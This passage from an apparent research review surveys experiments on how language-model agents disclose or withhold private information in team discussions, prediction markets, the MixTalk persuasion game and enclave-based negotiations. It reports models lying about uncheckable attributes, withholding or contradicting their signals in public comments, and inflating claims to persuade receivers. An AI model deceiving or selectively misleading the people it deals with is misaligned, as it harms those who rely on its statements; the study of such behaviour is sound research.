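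Mansuri and colleagues tested whether hidden disagreement causes the problem by replacing agents' public answers with their private ones. This helped GPT-4o-mini but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or a third newer model, because their public and private answers already mostly matched. Hidden disagreement therefore can't explain much of the newer models' difficulty. Other possible causes are selective sharing of evidence and the models' tendency to adopt the majority's answer even in private. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested.

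Agents hid their disagreement more often when the prompt discouraged dissent. One version told them that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and another warned that contradicting the group was costly and that the panel would be judged on cohesion. The second version shouldn't count as a test of free disclosure, because it told agents that speaking up had a cost.

### Training and prompting agents to share

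If agents leave facts out through habit, training might change that. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on a game in which agents hold different parts of a table of ratings and must find the best option. The reward for a true statement depends on how much it helps the listeners. For example, if a rating leads two listeners to each raise their probability for the right option from one quarter to one half, the reward is two bits, one for each listener. Repeating what everyone already knows earns no reward.

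On HiddenBench, which the models hadn't seen in training, the share of private facts they disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma-3-4B. These are modest gains for a method that directly rewards useful disclosure. Chen and colleagues also checked conversations from three benchmarks for common failures. The share in which agents withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%, while agents ignored their teammates' input less often.

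Before training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered correctly 65% and 64% of the time, although one disclosed a quarter of its private facts and the other more than two thirds. Both scores are more than twice the average Li and colleagues found, so results on HiddenBench depend heavily on how researchers run the discussion.

A coordinator can also ask agents for facts during the discussion. Babu and colleagues' system detects repetition and early agreement, then prompts an agent, usually the one that has spoken least, for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. It improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussions across 12 models. Agents are not rewarded for disclosing facts in this system or in the two-round exchange that Li and colleagues tried.

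A team of agents can answer a question correctly while leaving out much of what its members know, and the omission may matter only when someone asks a different question. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable facts about patients and disasters among agents and compared the results with those of a system that had all the facts. Dividing the facts reduced accuracy on the immediate question by 7% in one comparison and 12% in another, while the agents' reconstruction of the whole situation worsened by 34% in both. Some of that 34% loss may come from poor summaries of facts that agents did share.

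## An experiment on AI traders who can reveal their signals

The agents in the team experiments had instructions to help a group. Galanis instead tells each agent to maximise its own payoff. In this market, an agent can lose money by revealing information early, but not by revealing it at the last turn. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether AI agents notice when disclosure becomes free.

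In each market, three AI traders bet on whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in country A exceed 1 million, and each fact is Yes or No with equal probability. A Yes or No share pays £1 if that answer is correct. Each trader starts with £1,000. Traders 1, 2 and 3 take turns in that order, one per round, for three, six or nine rounds, so each trader moves twice in a six-round market.

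### How the market pays for information

The traders deal with a program, the market maker, and never directly with each other. The program sets prices by the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, a method that the economist Robin Hanson developed. If the outstanding shares are Y for Yes and N for No, the price of a Yes share in pounds is

e^(0.01 × Y) / (e^(0.01 × Y) + e^(0.01 × N))

and the price of a No share is £1 minus that. Each Yes share a trader buys pushes the price of the next one up slightly. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.75 takes about 110 shares and costs £69.30. If the answer turns out to be Yes, the trader makes about £40.50. If it is No, the trader loses the £69.30.

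More generally, a trader who moves the price of Yes from p to r earns

100 × ln(r / p) if the answer is Yes

100 × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if the answer is No

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes the same arrangement in terms of forecasts. Each trader receives the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the previous one, so it profits only by improving on the current price.

The table shows what happens to a trader who believes that Yes has a 75% chance and finds the price at 0.50.

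| Price at which the trader stops | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | £26.20 | −£35.70 | £10.80 |
| 0.75 | £40.50 | −£69.30 | £13.10 |
| 0.85 | £53.10 | −£120.40 | £9.70 |
| 0.95 | £64.20 | −£230.30 | −£9.40 |

A trader that considers only the current round does best by moving the price exactly to its own belief. The other traders can then read that belief from the price.

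### Four structures and a public comment

Galanis uses four combinations of rules and facts. The last column gives the price of Yes after each of the first three turns if every trader sets the price to its own belief and everyone knows this.

| Structure | What each trader knows | The answer is Yes if | The three facts | Correct answer | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
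| Medium | One fact | All three facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | One fact | All three facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very Hard | Two facts, a different pair for each trader | Exactly two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | No | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In half the markets, a trader can post a public comment along with its trade. These comments are cheap talk. The prompt asks for a public justification that the trader wants everyone to know, in addition to its private note, but doesn't tell the trader whether to share its signal.

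Comments could help most in the Very Hard structure. The price stays at 0.50 after the first two turns even if both traders act correctly, so trader 3 has to work out which possibilities the unchanged price rules out. An honest comment would make this reasoning unnecessary. Trader 1 knows facts B and C, and trader 2 knows A and C, so trader 2 would know the answer as soon as trader 1 stated B.

The main experiment ran in January 2026 with eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams each had three copies of one model, and four teams mixed different models. The teams played 3,500 markets in total. In half of the conditions, the prompt told traders to maximise their payoff in the current round only. In the other half, it told them to maximise their total payoff over all their rounds and to consider how a trade affects what others believe.

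### When early revelation is costly

Whether a trader loses by revealing its information early depends on how that information relates to what the other traders know. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) give the example of customers who bet on whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. Each customer has seen whether their own product broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, learning that one product broke doesn't change the probability that another did.

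Suppose good and bad materials are equally likely, and each of two customers has an observation that is correct 80% of the time. With the market maker described above, the customer who trades first expects to earn £19 and the second expects £13, because the price already reflects much of what the second customer knows. Both therefore want to trade first. Chen and colleagues prove that trading truthfully at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium in such cases.

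Votes in an election are different, because each is cast independently and together they determine the result. In a small version, Alice and Bob each look at one coin, and Yes pays only if both coins show heads. The price starts at 0.25. Whoever trades on their coin first expects to earn £22, while the other, who then knows both coins, expects to earn £35.

If the order of play is Alice, Bob, Alice, she should do nothing on her first turn. Bob has only one turn, so he trades on what he knows, and Alice then collects the £35. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) states that, for this order of play, revealing her information at once is an equilibrium for Alice if the two pieces of information are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the other is known. If they are complements, meaning each is worth more once the other is known, waiting until her last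 turn is an equilibrium.

*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) extends the analysis to any number of traders and turns. When signals are independent, as the coins are, in every equilibrium a trader reveals nothing until everyone who finishes earlier has made their last move. In a nine-round market with three traders, trader 1 finishes first, in round 7. It may reveal its signal at any of its turns, because the others will withhold theirs until after round 7. Trader 2 would wait for round 8 and trader 3 for round 9.

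People seem to roughly follow this logic. According to Gao and colleagues, Jian and Sami (2010) ran such markets in a laboratory and found that participants behaved in line with the theory when everyone knew the order of play in advance.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the markets that Galanis ran. It requires every signal to be informative whatever the other signals are, but in the Hard structure a single No settles the answer, so the other facts become irrelevant. In the Very Hard structure the traders' information overlaps, a case that Gao and colleagues leave mostly open. A direct calculation still shows the direction of the incentives. Each figure in the table is an average over all possible facts, assuming that the price starts at the probability implied by the rules and that traders reveal all they know, one after another.

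| Structure | Expected profit of the first to reveal | Of the second | Of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | £13 | £22 | £35 |
| Medium and Hard | £10 | £11 | £17 |
| Very Hard | £14 | £52 | £0 |

A trader does best by going last in the three easier structures and by going second in the Very Hard one, where two traders' facts settle the answer and leave the third trader nothing to earn. So in all four structures, a trader with turns still to come has some reason to keep quiet, provided someone else will reveal first.

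A vague comment hides a trader's signal only if its trades don't reveal it either. In the equilibrium that Gao and colleagues describe, a trader who is hiding its signal moves the price only to the probability that anyone could compute from the rules. In a Hard market that opens at 0.50, the trader pushes the price down to 0.125 and stops. A trader who stops at 0.25, its true belief, reveals that its fact is Yes, even if its comment doesn't say so.

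### Why the last comment cannot lower a trader's profit

After its last trade, a trader holds some amount of cash, some Yes shares and some No shares. Its final wealth in pounds is

cash + Yes shares if the answer is Yes

cash + No shares if the answer is No

The computer fixed the three facts before trading began, so no comment can change the answer. The other traders may respond to a comment by moving the price, but the price doesn't appear in either line. The program carries out the trade that accompanies the comment before the other traders take their next turn, so they can't interfere with that trade either. The trader's wealth is therefore the same whatever it writes at that point.

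At an earlier turn the argument fails, because the trader still has trades to make.

For the same reason, an honest comment at the last turn can't raise the trader's profit either. But Chen and colleagues prove that a trader does strictly best at its last turn by moving the price to its true belief, so revealing information through a trade is profitable.

The comment may still benefit a competitor. If it lets the next trader move the price from 0.50 to the correct answer, that trader earns about £69 at the market maker's expense. A trader could therefore stay silent out of rivalry.

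### What the traders disclosed

To measure disclosure, Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the trading models, to classify every public comment. Each comment either truthfully revealed the trader's signal, avoided disclosing it or stated the opposite. In the Very Hard structure, where each trader had two signals, the model classified disclosure of each signal separately.

A regression then estimated how each feature of a market shifts comments along the scale from revealing to withholding to lying. A negative coefficient means a shift towards revealing. For example, the coefficient for round 3 relative to round 1 is −0.665, which multiplies the odds that a trader withholds or lies in a comment by about 0.51. If traders withheld or lied in half of their comments in round 1, they would do so in about a third of their comments in round 3.

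Across all markets, the coefficients were −0.665 in round 3, −0.560 in round 6 and −0.487 in round 9. In rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8 they were between −0.081 and −0.205. Galanis calls this a sawtooth pattern. At first sight, it suggests that traders reveal more when the game is about to end, since the markets last three, six or nine rounds.

But each trader has its own last turn, and Galanis checks those too. In six-round markets, the coefficient was −0.278 at trader 1's last turn and −0.145 at trader 2's. In nine-round markets, it was −0.183 and −0.062. Only −0.278 differs significantly from zero. In round 6 of the nine-round markets, the coefficient was −0.615, even though trader 3 moves again in round 9 and could still profit from secrecy. Galanis concludes that traders respond to round numbers that look like endings, and that the results are evidence against *backward induction*, which means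 planning by working back from one's last move.

### The same figures arranged by trader

Rounds 3, 6 and 9 are always trader 3's turns, so the next table shows the same coefficients by trader. Each coefficient compares a round with round 1 of markets of the same length, so the coefficient for trader 1's first turn is zero by definition.

| Turn | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
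| Three-round markets, only turn | 0 | −0.426 | −0.628 |
| Six-round markets, first turn | 0 | −0.364 | −0.696 |
| Six-round markets, last turn | −0.278 | −0.145 | −0.510 |
| Nine-round markets, first turn | 0 | −0.388 | −0.645 |
| Nine-round markets, second turn | −0.114 | −0.161 | −0.615 |
| Nine-round markets, last turn | −0.183 | −0.062 | −0.482 |

Most of the sawtooth comes from differences between traders. Trader 3 revealed more than the other two at every turn, which explains the spike in round 6, when it spoke again. The comments of traders 2 and 3 were, if anything, slightly less revealing at their last turn than at their first, while trader 1 became slightly more open. The regression compares every round with round 1, so it doesn't test whether the changes within traders 2 and 3 are larger than chance would produce.

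Galanis acknowledges the overlap between round numbers and trader 3 but considers it immaterial because no trader adjusts to its own horizon under either reading. That is a fair point about planning, but the overlap still matters for the explanation. To treat round 3 or round 6 as a possible ending, a trader in a nine-round market would presumably need to know that some markets are that short. Galanis writes that the prompt states the possible lengths, but the full prompt printed in the paper gives only the length of the current market.

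Trader 3 could differ from the others for more ordinary reasons. Two traders have already moved the price and commented by the time it first speaks, so it may have more to explain or less to protect. It is also the only trader that ever holds a No, which happens in the Medium structure. The models keep the same positions within each of the four mixed teams, and Claude Haiku 3.5 is trader 3 in two of them. Markets of four or five rounds would help to separate these explanations, because trader 3 would no longer move last.

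### Whether the traders respond to the cost of disclosure

Comparing markets of different lengths would be a better test, and the data already allow it. In a three-round market, every trader moves only once, so commenting can't reduce their later profits. In a longer market, the same trader in the same round still has more turns. If traders kept quiet to protect later profits, they should withhold more in the early rounds of longer markets than in the same rounds of three-round markets.

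They did not. Compared with three-round markets, the coefficient was −0.036 for six-round markets and −0.017 for nine-round ones. Neither differs significantly from zero, and both have the opposite sign from the one predicted. The comparison holds the trader's position and the round number fixed, so the special behaviour of trader 3 doesn't affect it.

Comparing traders with different instructions provides another test. A trader told to maximise only its payoff in the current round has no stake in what others do later, so by that objective it loses nothing by revealing its signal at any turn. A trader told to maximise its total payoff may lose something by revealing. The odds of withholding or lying differed by only about 1% between the two groups, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% lower to 17% higher. However, this estimate averages over all rounds, so it could miss a trader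 who becomes more secretive at early turns and more open at the last.

The results by model ability are odder still, because they are the reverse of what we would expect if abler models understood the incentives better and preferred honesty when they had nothing to lose by it. Galanis scored the models on a general ability index, which ranged from 7 to 46. In three-round markets, where traders had nothing to lose by revealing their signals, moving from the bottom of the index to the top raised the odds of withholding or lying by about two thirds. In six-round and nine-round markets, it lowered them by about 30% and 24%.

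All this supports the finding that traders don't adjust their comments to their own horizon, but it doesn't show that they can't plan. Galanis argues that a trader who reasons about its horizon should reveal its signal at its last move. But a trader that cares only about profit is indifferent at that move, so it can plan perfectly and still post a vague comment unless we add a tie-breaking rule, such as a slight preference for honesty. Withholding the signal at the last move is therefore evidence that a trader lacks either the ability to plan or such a preference, but it doesn't show which.

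Trades would give a cleaner test of planning, because a trader that fails to trade on its information at its last turn loses money in expectation. We can therefore predict that it will trade on that information without assuming it prefers to be honest.

Trader 3's choice to reveal its signal in round 6 of the nine-round markets looks like a more serious mistake, because a private signal could still be worth something then, although five turns of trading may already have revealed it.

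### One market in detail

Galanis prints part of a six-round market with the Easy rules that shows how little a vague comment can conceal. Trader 1 knew that fact A was Yes and correctly put the chance of a Yes answer at 75%. The price was 0.50, so the trader should have bought about 110 shares, but it bought 534, which pushed the price to 0.995. In its private note, it wrongly said that this price was still below its belief of 0.75. It paid £465 for shares that were worth £400.50 by its own estimate.

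In public, trader 1 wrote only that it thought the probability was significantly higher than 0.50, without mentioning fact A. But a trader who knew that fact A was No would have put the probability at 0.25, so anyone who believed the comment could infer that fact A was Yes. Trader 1's purchase also suggested this. Traders 2 and 3 then bought 500 Yes shares each and posted equally general comments.

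Round 4 was trader 1's last turn. The trader again left fact A out of its comment, and it told the others that it would watch events before trading again in future rounds. Privately, it wrote that it should "preserve optionality for rounds 5 and 6", in which it had no turn. This is more direct evidence of a planning failure than the regression, because the trader wrote as if it had turns left in a note that nobody else would see, but it comes from only one trader in one market.

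The prompt may have contributed to the error. It gives the current round, the total number of rounds and the order of play, but the trader has to work out that it won't move again. It also describes the private note as something the trader will see in its next turn, even when there is no next turn.

Poor trading was also common. The average trader lost £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. Traders who misjudge the value of their own shares are unlikely to be withholding signals as part of a careful plan.

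### Harder questions and news of past results

Traders withheld or lied more often in the three harder structures than in the Easy one. Relative to Easy, the coefficients were +1.198 for Medium, +0.907 for Hard and +1.369 for Very Hard, so the odds of withholding or lying were between 2.5 and 3.9 times as high. Galanis describes this as an effect of complexity. However, the Medium and Hard structures have identical rules and differ only in trader 3's fact, and traders withheld more in Medium, which is supposedly easier.

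Another possible explanation is that the prompt asks traders to justify their trades. In the Easy structure, a trader whose fact is Yes has a good reason to buy Yes shares, and its fact is the obvious justification. In the Hard structure, a trader whose fact is Yes still thinks the answer is probably No. If the price is 0.50, it should buy No shares, and it can justify this by noting that all three facts would have to be Yes for the answer to be Yes. Its own fact is evidence against the trade, so it may leave the fact out without meaning to hide it.

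Telling traders about earlier results had the largest effect of any change to the instructions. Before the second half of the January markets, Galanis added a summary of the first half to the prompt. The coefficient was +0.861, so the odds of withholding or lying were about 2.4 times as high with the summary.

The summary gave each trader its own intelligence score and those of its two competitors. It also stated that stronger groups leave less profit for each member and that public comments do not affect the market's accuracy. The summary did not change the cost of commenting. Traders may have concluded that comments were pointless, or the scores may have led them to treat the market more like a contest. Galanis ran these markets after the others instead of assigning them at random, but used the same versions of the models, so a change in the models is an unlikely cause.

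The coefficient also can't show whether the traders became more silent or more dishonest. The scale places withholding between revealing and lying, so moves from honesty to silence and from silence to lying both raise the coefficient. Galanis labels the whole scale "deception", which is misleading for comments that merely omit the signal.

A separate measure, which Galanis calls information hoarding, compares the lengths of private notes and public comments. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the summary of past results widened the gap by about 15 words. Length is a poor guide to disclosure here, because a trader who writes only "Fact A is Yes" has disclosed everything it knows.

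### Comments, prices and newer models

Allowing comments did not make the final prices more accurate on average. Galanis expected this because a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that, in markets like these, all private information reaches the price in every equilibrium if trading continues long enough. Comments would then add no information to the price. But in the Very Hard structure, the typical market ended near 0.50, which is uninformative. The private information had not reached the price, so comments could have made it much more accurate.

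In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price rose from 69% to 100% in the Medium structure, and rose less in the Easy and Hard structures. It stayed about the same, at 17%, in the Very Hard structure, where two thirds of the markets ended close to 0.50.

The analysis of these newer April markets covers only prices and leaves out the comments, which half of the markets allowed. Every result about comments comes from the January models, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 reveals its signal when doing so is free.

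The prices do limit how well communication can have worked. Of the 144 Very Hard markets in April, 72 allowed comments and 24 ended near the correct price. Even if all 24 allowed comments, at least two thirds of the markets with comments failed. In each of these failures, trader 1 could have given trader 2 the complete answer in its first comment. Either it didn't, or trader 2 didn't believe the answer or didn't use it correctly, or a later trade moved the price away again.

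## Experiments on AI agents whose claims can be checked or whose disclosures are protected

The comments in Galanis's markets were cheap talk. When a receiver can check claims for free, the unraveling argument predicts that almost every sender who wants to look good will disclose. The closest experiment to this case with AI agents is MixTalk, the persuasion game in which senders pay for every claim and receivers can check only some of them.

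### How MixTalk works

Mahmud and colleagues set the game in three scenarios, in which a job applicant writes to a recruiter, a patient to an insurer, or a used-car seller to a buyer. The sender knows 12 attributes in the small version and 24 in the large one, each with a value from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them, such as a coding score or a car's service record, but not the others, such as teamwork or ride comfort. It may make two to four checks in the small version and three to eight in the large one. Each check costs money, and some checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out, and earns more for more accurate estimates.

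For some attributes, the sender gains only if the receiver's estimate is exactly right, while for the others it gains from a higher estimate, whatever the true value. Both sides know which attributes are which. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion and still pays its fees.

In one recruitment episode reported by Mahmud and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast claimed the top value for the applicant's job readiness, delivery speed and teamwork, none of which the receiver could check. It claimed the lowest value for the completeness of the applicant's work evidence, which the receiver could check, and a check returned the same value.

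### How much the senders left out

The *omission* score is the total weight of the attributes the sender didn't mention. An attribute's weight is its share of the sender's possible payoff, so a score of 0.52 means the sender said nothing about attributes worth 52% of that payoff. The table also gives the approximate number of claims per message, which follows from the omission score if all attributes have equal weight.

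| Sender | Omission, 12 attributes | Omission, 24 attributes | Claims, 12 attributes | Claims, 24 attributes | Average payoff, 12 attributes | Average payoff, 24 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 | 11 | 12 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 11 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.54 | 10 | 11 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 | 6 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
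| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.60 | 6 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Four of the five models made about the same number of claims in both versions, although they had twice as much to report in the large one. The fees don't obviously explain this, because under most of the settings a claim with the same listed price costs slightly less in the large version, relative to the weight of an average attribute. These models may have been writing messages of a familiar length instead of weighing each claim.

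Omitting information did not raise earnings either. In the small version, the two models that omitted the most earned the least. Part of the difference may come from lying, since GPT-4.1-mini never lied and Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking often did. But GPT-5-mini rarely lied about checkable attributes and still earned 0.51. Gemini 3 Flash's omissions look more like poor play than strategy. It lied about checkable attributes as much as Kimi did in the small version, and its written justifications scored only about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while every other model scored at least 3.7.

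### What the full-disclosure prediction covers

The unraveling argument applies only to MixTalk attributes that the receiver can check and for which the sender wants a high estimate. If the receiver assumes an average value of 2 when the sender leaves out such an attribute, the sender gains from disclosing it only when its value is 3 or 4.

If nobody can check an attribute, a sender could claim a 4 whatever its true value, so there is no reason to treat silence as especially bad news. A sender that wants an accurate estimate should disclose whenever the gain in accuracy is worth the fee.

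The published omission scores combine all values, so a score of about 0.5 could come from a good strategy against a trusting receiver or from leaving things out at random.

### How the receivers read silence

Mahmud and colleagues measure receivers' reaction to silence with a *pessimism* score. It compares the receiver's estimate of each omitted attribute with the prior average, meaning the value to expect before reading the message:

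pessimism = sum over omitted attributes of (prior average − estimate) × weight

The weights reflect how much each attribute matters to the receiver. A score of zero means that, on balance, the receiver assumed average values for the missing attributes, and a positive score means it assumed worse-than-average values.

In the large version, senders omitted 59% of the weight on average. The score was 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash, −0.01 for Kimi K2 Thinking and −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini. These three models evidently did not assume the worst about the omitted information. A receiver that did would score about 0.30 if values run from 0 to 1 and the prior averages are near the middle.

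The small version is harder to interpret because senders omitted only 28% of the weight, so even a receiver that always assumed the worst would score only about 0.14. Pessimism scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.10 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so Grok may have been fairly skeptical. Gemini, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini, however, scored lower in the large version than in the small one. If they had drawn the same inference from each gap in both versions, their scores should have risen with the number of gaps.

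The prompt probably contributed to this. It instructs receivers to use the prior default for an omitted attribute if they have no relevant information, and it doesn't mention that the omission may itself be informative. A receiver that assumes average values could therefore be following instructions. People in disclosure games also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld, even though they weren't given a similar instruction.

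The five receivers had similar accuracy scores, from 0.83 to 0.86 in the small version and from 0.75 to 0.77 in the large one, so no model gained much by interpreting silence better than the others. Their payoffs varied far more, mostly because some spent too much on checks. In the small version, GPT-4.1-mini spent so much that its average payoff was −0.20, while GPT-5-mini earned 0.56 with the same accuracy.

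### When every disclosed value is true

Mahmud and colleagues also varied how far the receiver could rely on the sender's claims, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When Grok could make claims freely and the receiver couldn't check them, Grok lied much more about both kinds of attribute. In another variant, called Disclosure, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, and Grok mostly stopped lying but left out more information.

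The Disclosure variant comes close to the game that Grossman and Milgrom described, since the sender can effectively only reveal the truth or stay silent. The increase in omission may not be evidence against unraveling, however, because this variant apparently kept the fees for making claims, which justify some omissions even when the receiver is skeptical. Mahmud and colleagues mention setting the claim costs to zero only for the variant without checks.

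Some of the increase may also be a side effect of preventing lies. In the ordinary game, a sender with a poor value can misstate it, admit it or omit it. If misstating is impossible, the sender is likely to omit some of the values it would have lied about. Replacing lies with omissions can still help the receiver, and GPT-5-mini was most accurate in the Disclosure variant despite the additional omissions.

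GPT-5-mini became more pessimistic about those gaps as claims became less credible. The theory predicts the opposite, because silence should be most suspicious when the sender could easily have proved a good value. The model seems to have reacted out of a general distrust of the sender, without inferring why the sender had left out that attribute. These results all come from one pair of models, so other pairs might behave differently.

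### The missing test of unraveling

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of language models in the Grossman–Milgrom game, where proof is free to send and check. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same theory. It turns historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which the prosecution wants a conviction whatever the truth is and the court wants to reach the right verdict. In the main evaluation, a script plays the prosecution and presents all the evidence over three rounds to a language model playing the court, so this evaluation doesn't test whether a model would withhold evidence.

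The experiment mainly tests how models revise their beliefs, but it is also relevant to delayed disclosure. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. After the first round, it convicted in 87% of cases when the most incriminating evidence came first and in 22% when that evidence came last. Some difference is reasonable, because the first round presented different evidence in the two conditions. Across the models, however, the order affected verdicts more than Bayes' rule allows. A sender might therefore influence such a receiver by delaying a fact, even if it eventually reveals that fact.

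### Disclosure on condition that the other side cooperates

A sender may withhold proof that would help it if the proof would also reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that may go to war over a territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, and country 1 doesn't.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win 80% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war and rejects any smaller share, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 thinks the army has a 20% chance of being strong, its best choice is to offer 0.2 and risk war.

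Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack that site. Country 1 would have no reason to offer a strong country 2 more than 0.7, which country 2 already expects from war. Inspection would therefore leave country 2 worse off by the damage from the attack, so it refuses, and unraveling fails.

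Both sides would do better if country 2 could admit the inspectors on condition that country 1 offered 0.8 and left the weak point alone. Country 2 would gain 0.1 compared with war, and country 1 would keep 0.2, also 0.1 more than it expects from fighting a strong army.

DiGiovanni and Clifton model such conditions with programs that can read one another before they disclose anything or act. Each program discloses its private information and carries out the agreed plan if the others do the same. If one doesn't, the rest tell it nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each agent expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition, where efficient means that no agent could do better without another doing worse. It also includes many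 inefficient outcomes, so the theorem doesn't predict that agents with these abilities will share what they know.

Programs that wait to see what the others do could check one another forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton give each program a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking further, and use a shared random signal to make all the programs do so together. A player who cheats can exploit this, but if ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

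DiGiovanni and Clifton state that no current AI system or human institution has the necessary transparency and power to commit itself. An agent would have to show that the code it presents controls its behaviour, which is difficult if its commitments are implicit in a neural network. They suggest agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's code. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

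### Deleting the disclosure if no deal follows

The proposal by Stephenson and colleagues also relies on deletion but requires less of the agents, which only have to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. Even partial disclosure is then more profitable than silence. In their example of an invention worth 80, the inventor would earn 40 by staying silent, 50 by disclosing half of the invention's value, and 60 by disclosing all of it.

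The protection has a limit, because the companies that run the hardware could collude to steal the secret. Suppose the inventor encrypts the secret so that k of these companies would have to work together to read it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and each company would pay a penalty C if caught, stealing isn't worthwhile as long as the secret's value is no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

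With a 50% chance of detection, a secret that one company could read is safe up to a value of C. If three companies would have to collude, the limit rises to 21C. An inventor with a more valuable secret should disclose only as much as the enclave can protect.

The inventor could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention and keep the rest hidden. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which facts to ask for. In their example, a buyer learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline and expects a forklift, but receives an elephant. Inside the enclave, by contrast, the buyer's agent can examine the whole invention.

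Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. A spending limit caps how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject a low offer. Neither safeguard helps if the seller's agent is too cautious to disclose the invention.

### How ten models responded to evidence of safety

Bottazzi and Park tested how much language models disclose when they act for an inventor. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and the model sent one reply. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what share of the confidential details the reply revealed. Ten models each handled ten inventions, five times in each of four conditions.

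Bottazzi and Park tested the model in four conditions. In one, they told it that it was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak. In another, they told it that it was in an enclave but gave it no way to check. In the other two, they told it that it was in an enclave and required it to request an *attestation*, a certificate from the hardware that confirms which program is running. The certificate was valid in one of these two conditions and invalid in the other.

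| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed, no check | Enclave claimed, check passed | Enclave claimed, check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 89% | 93% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 53% | 79% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 64% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 41% | 60% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 15% | 23% | 45% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 44% | 36% | 11% |
| Grok 3 | 17% | 18% | 28% | 6% |
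| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 75% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 47% | 9% |

In theory, the average model should have disclosed less without protection and more with it. GPT-5.2 came closest to full disclosure when the check passed, but it also revealed 44% of the details when the check failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was cautious in every condition.

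Three models disclosed less after a successful check than when they had only the unsupported claim. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably recognise danger but can't reliably verify safety. However, the models with a check also had to call a tool and take its result into account, which could itself have changed how much they disclosed. The two conditions with a check had identical prompts and differed only in the result. All ten models disclosed more when the check passed than when it failed, so they responded to the result in the right direction, though by very different amounts.

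Disclosure by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most between the unsupported claim and the successful check. With a valid certificate, more than half of each model's replies revealed nothing. The models may have treated the certificate as unreliable, but a reply that only reported the successful check or asked for the buyer's terms would also have been scored as revealing nothing.

Even a low score after a successful check isn't clear evidence of a mistake. The prompt included an instruction to balance progress towards a deal against privacy and the risk of leaks, and a note that real enclaves aren't perfectly secure. The score also covers only the first reply, and a negotiator may reasonably plan to reveal the details in stages. The enclave and the certificate were also simulated, so doubts about them would have been correct.

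The results show that models adjust how much they disclose when the described risk changes. But Galanis's traders didn't adjust their comments when disclosure no longer had a downside, possibly because they had to work this out from the order of play. Bottazzi and Park, by contrast, stated the risk outright and told the models to consider it.

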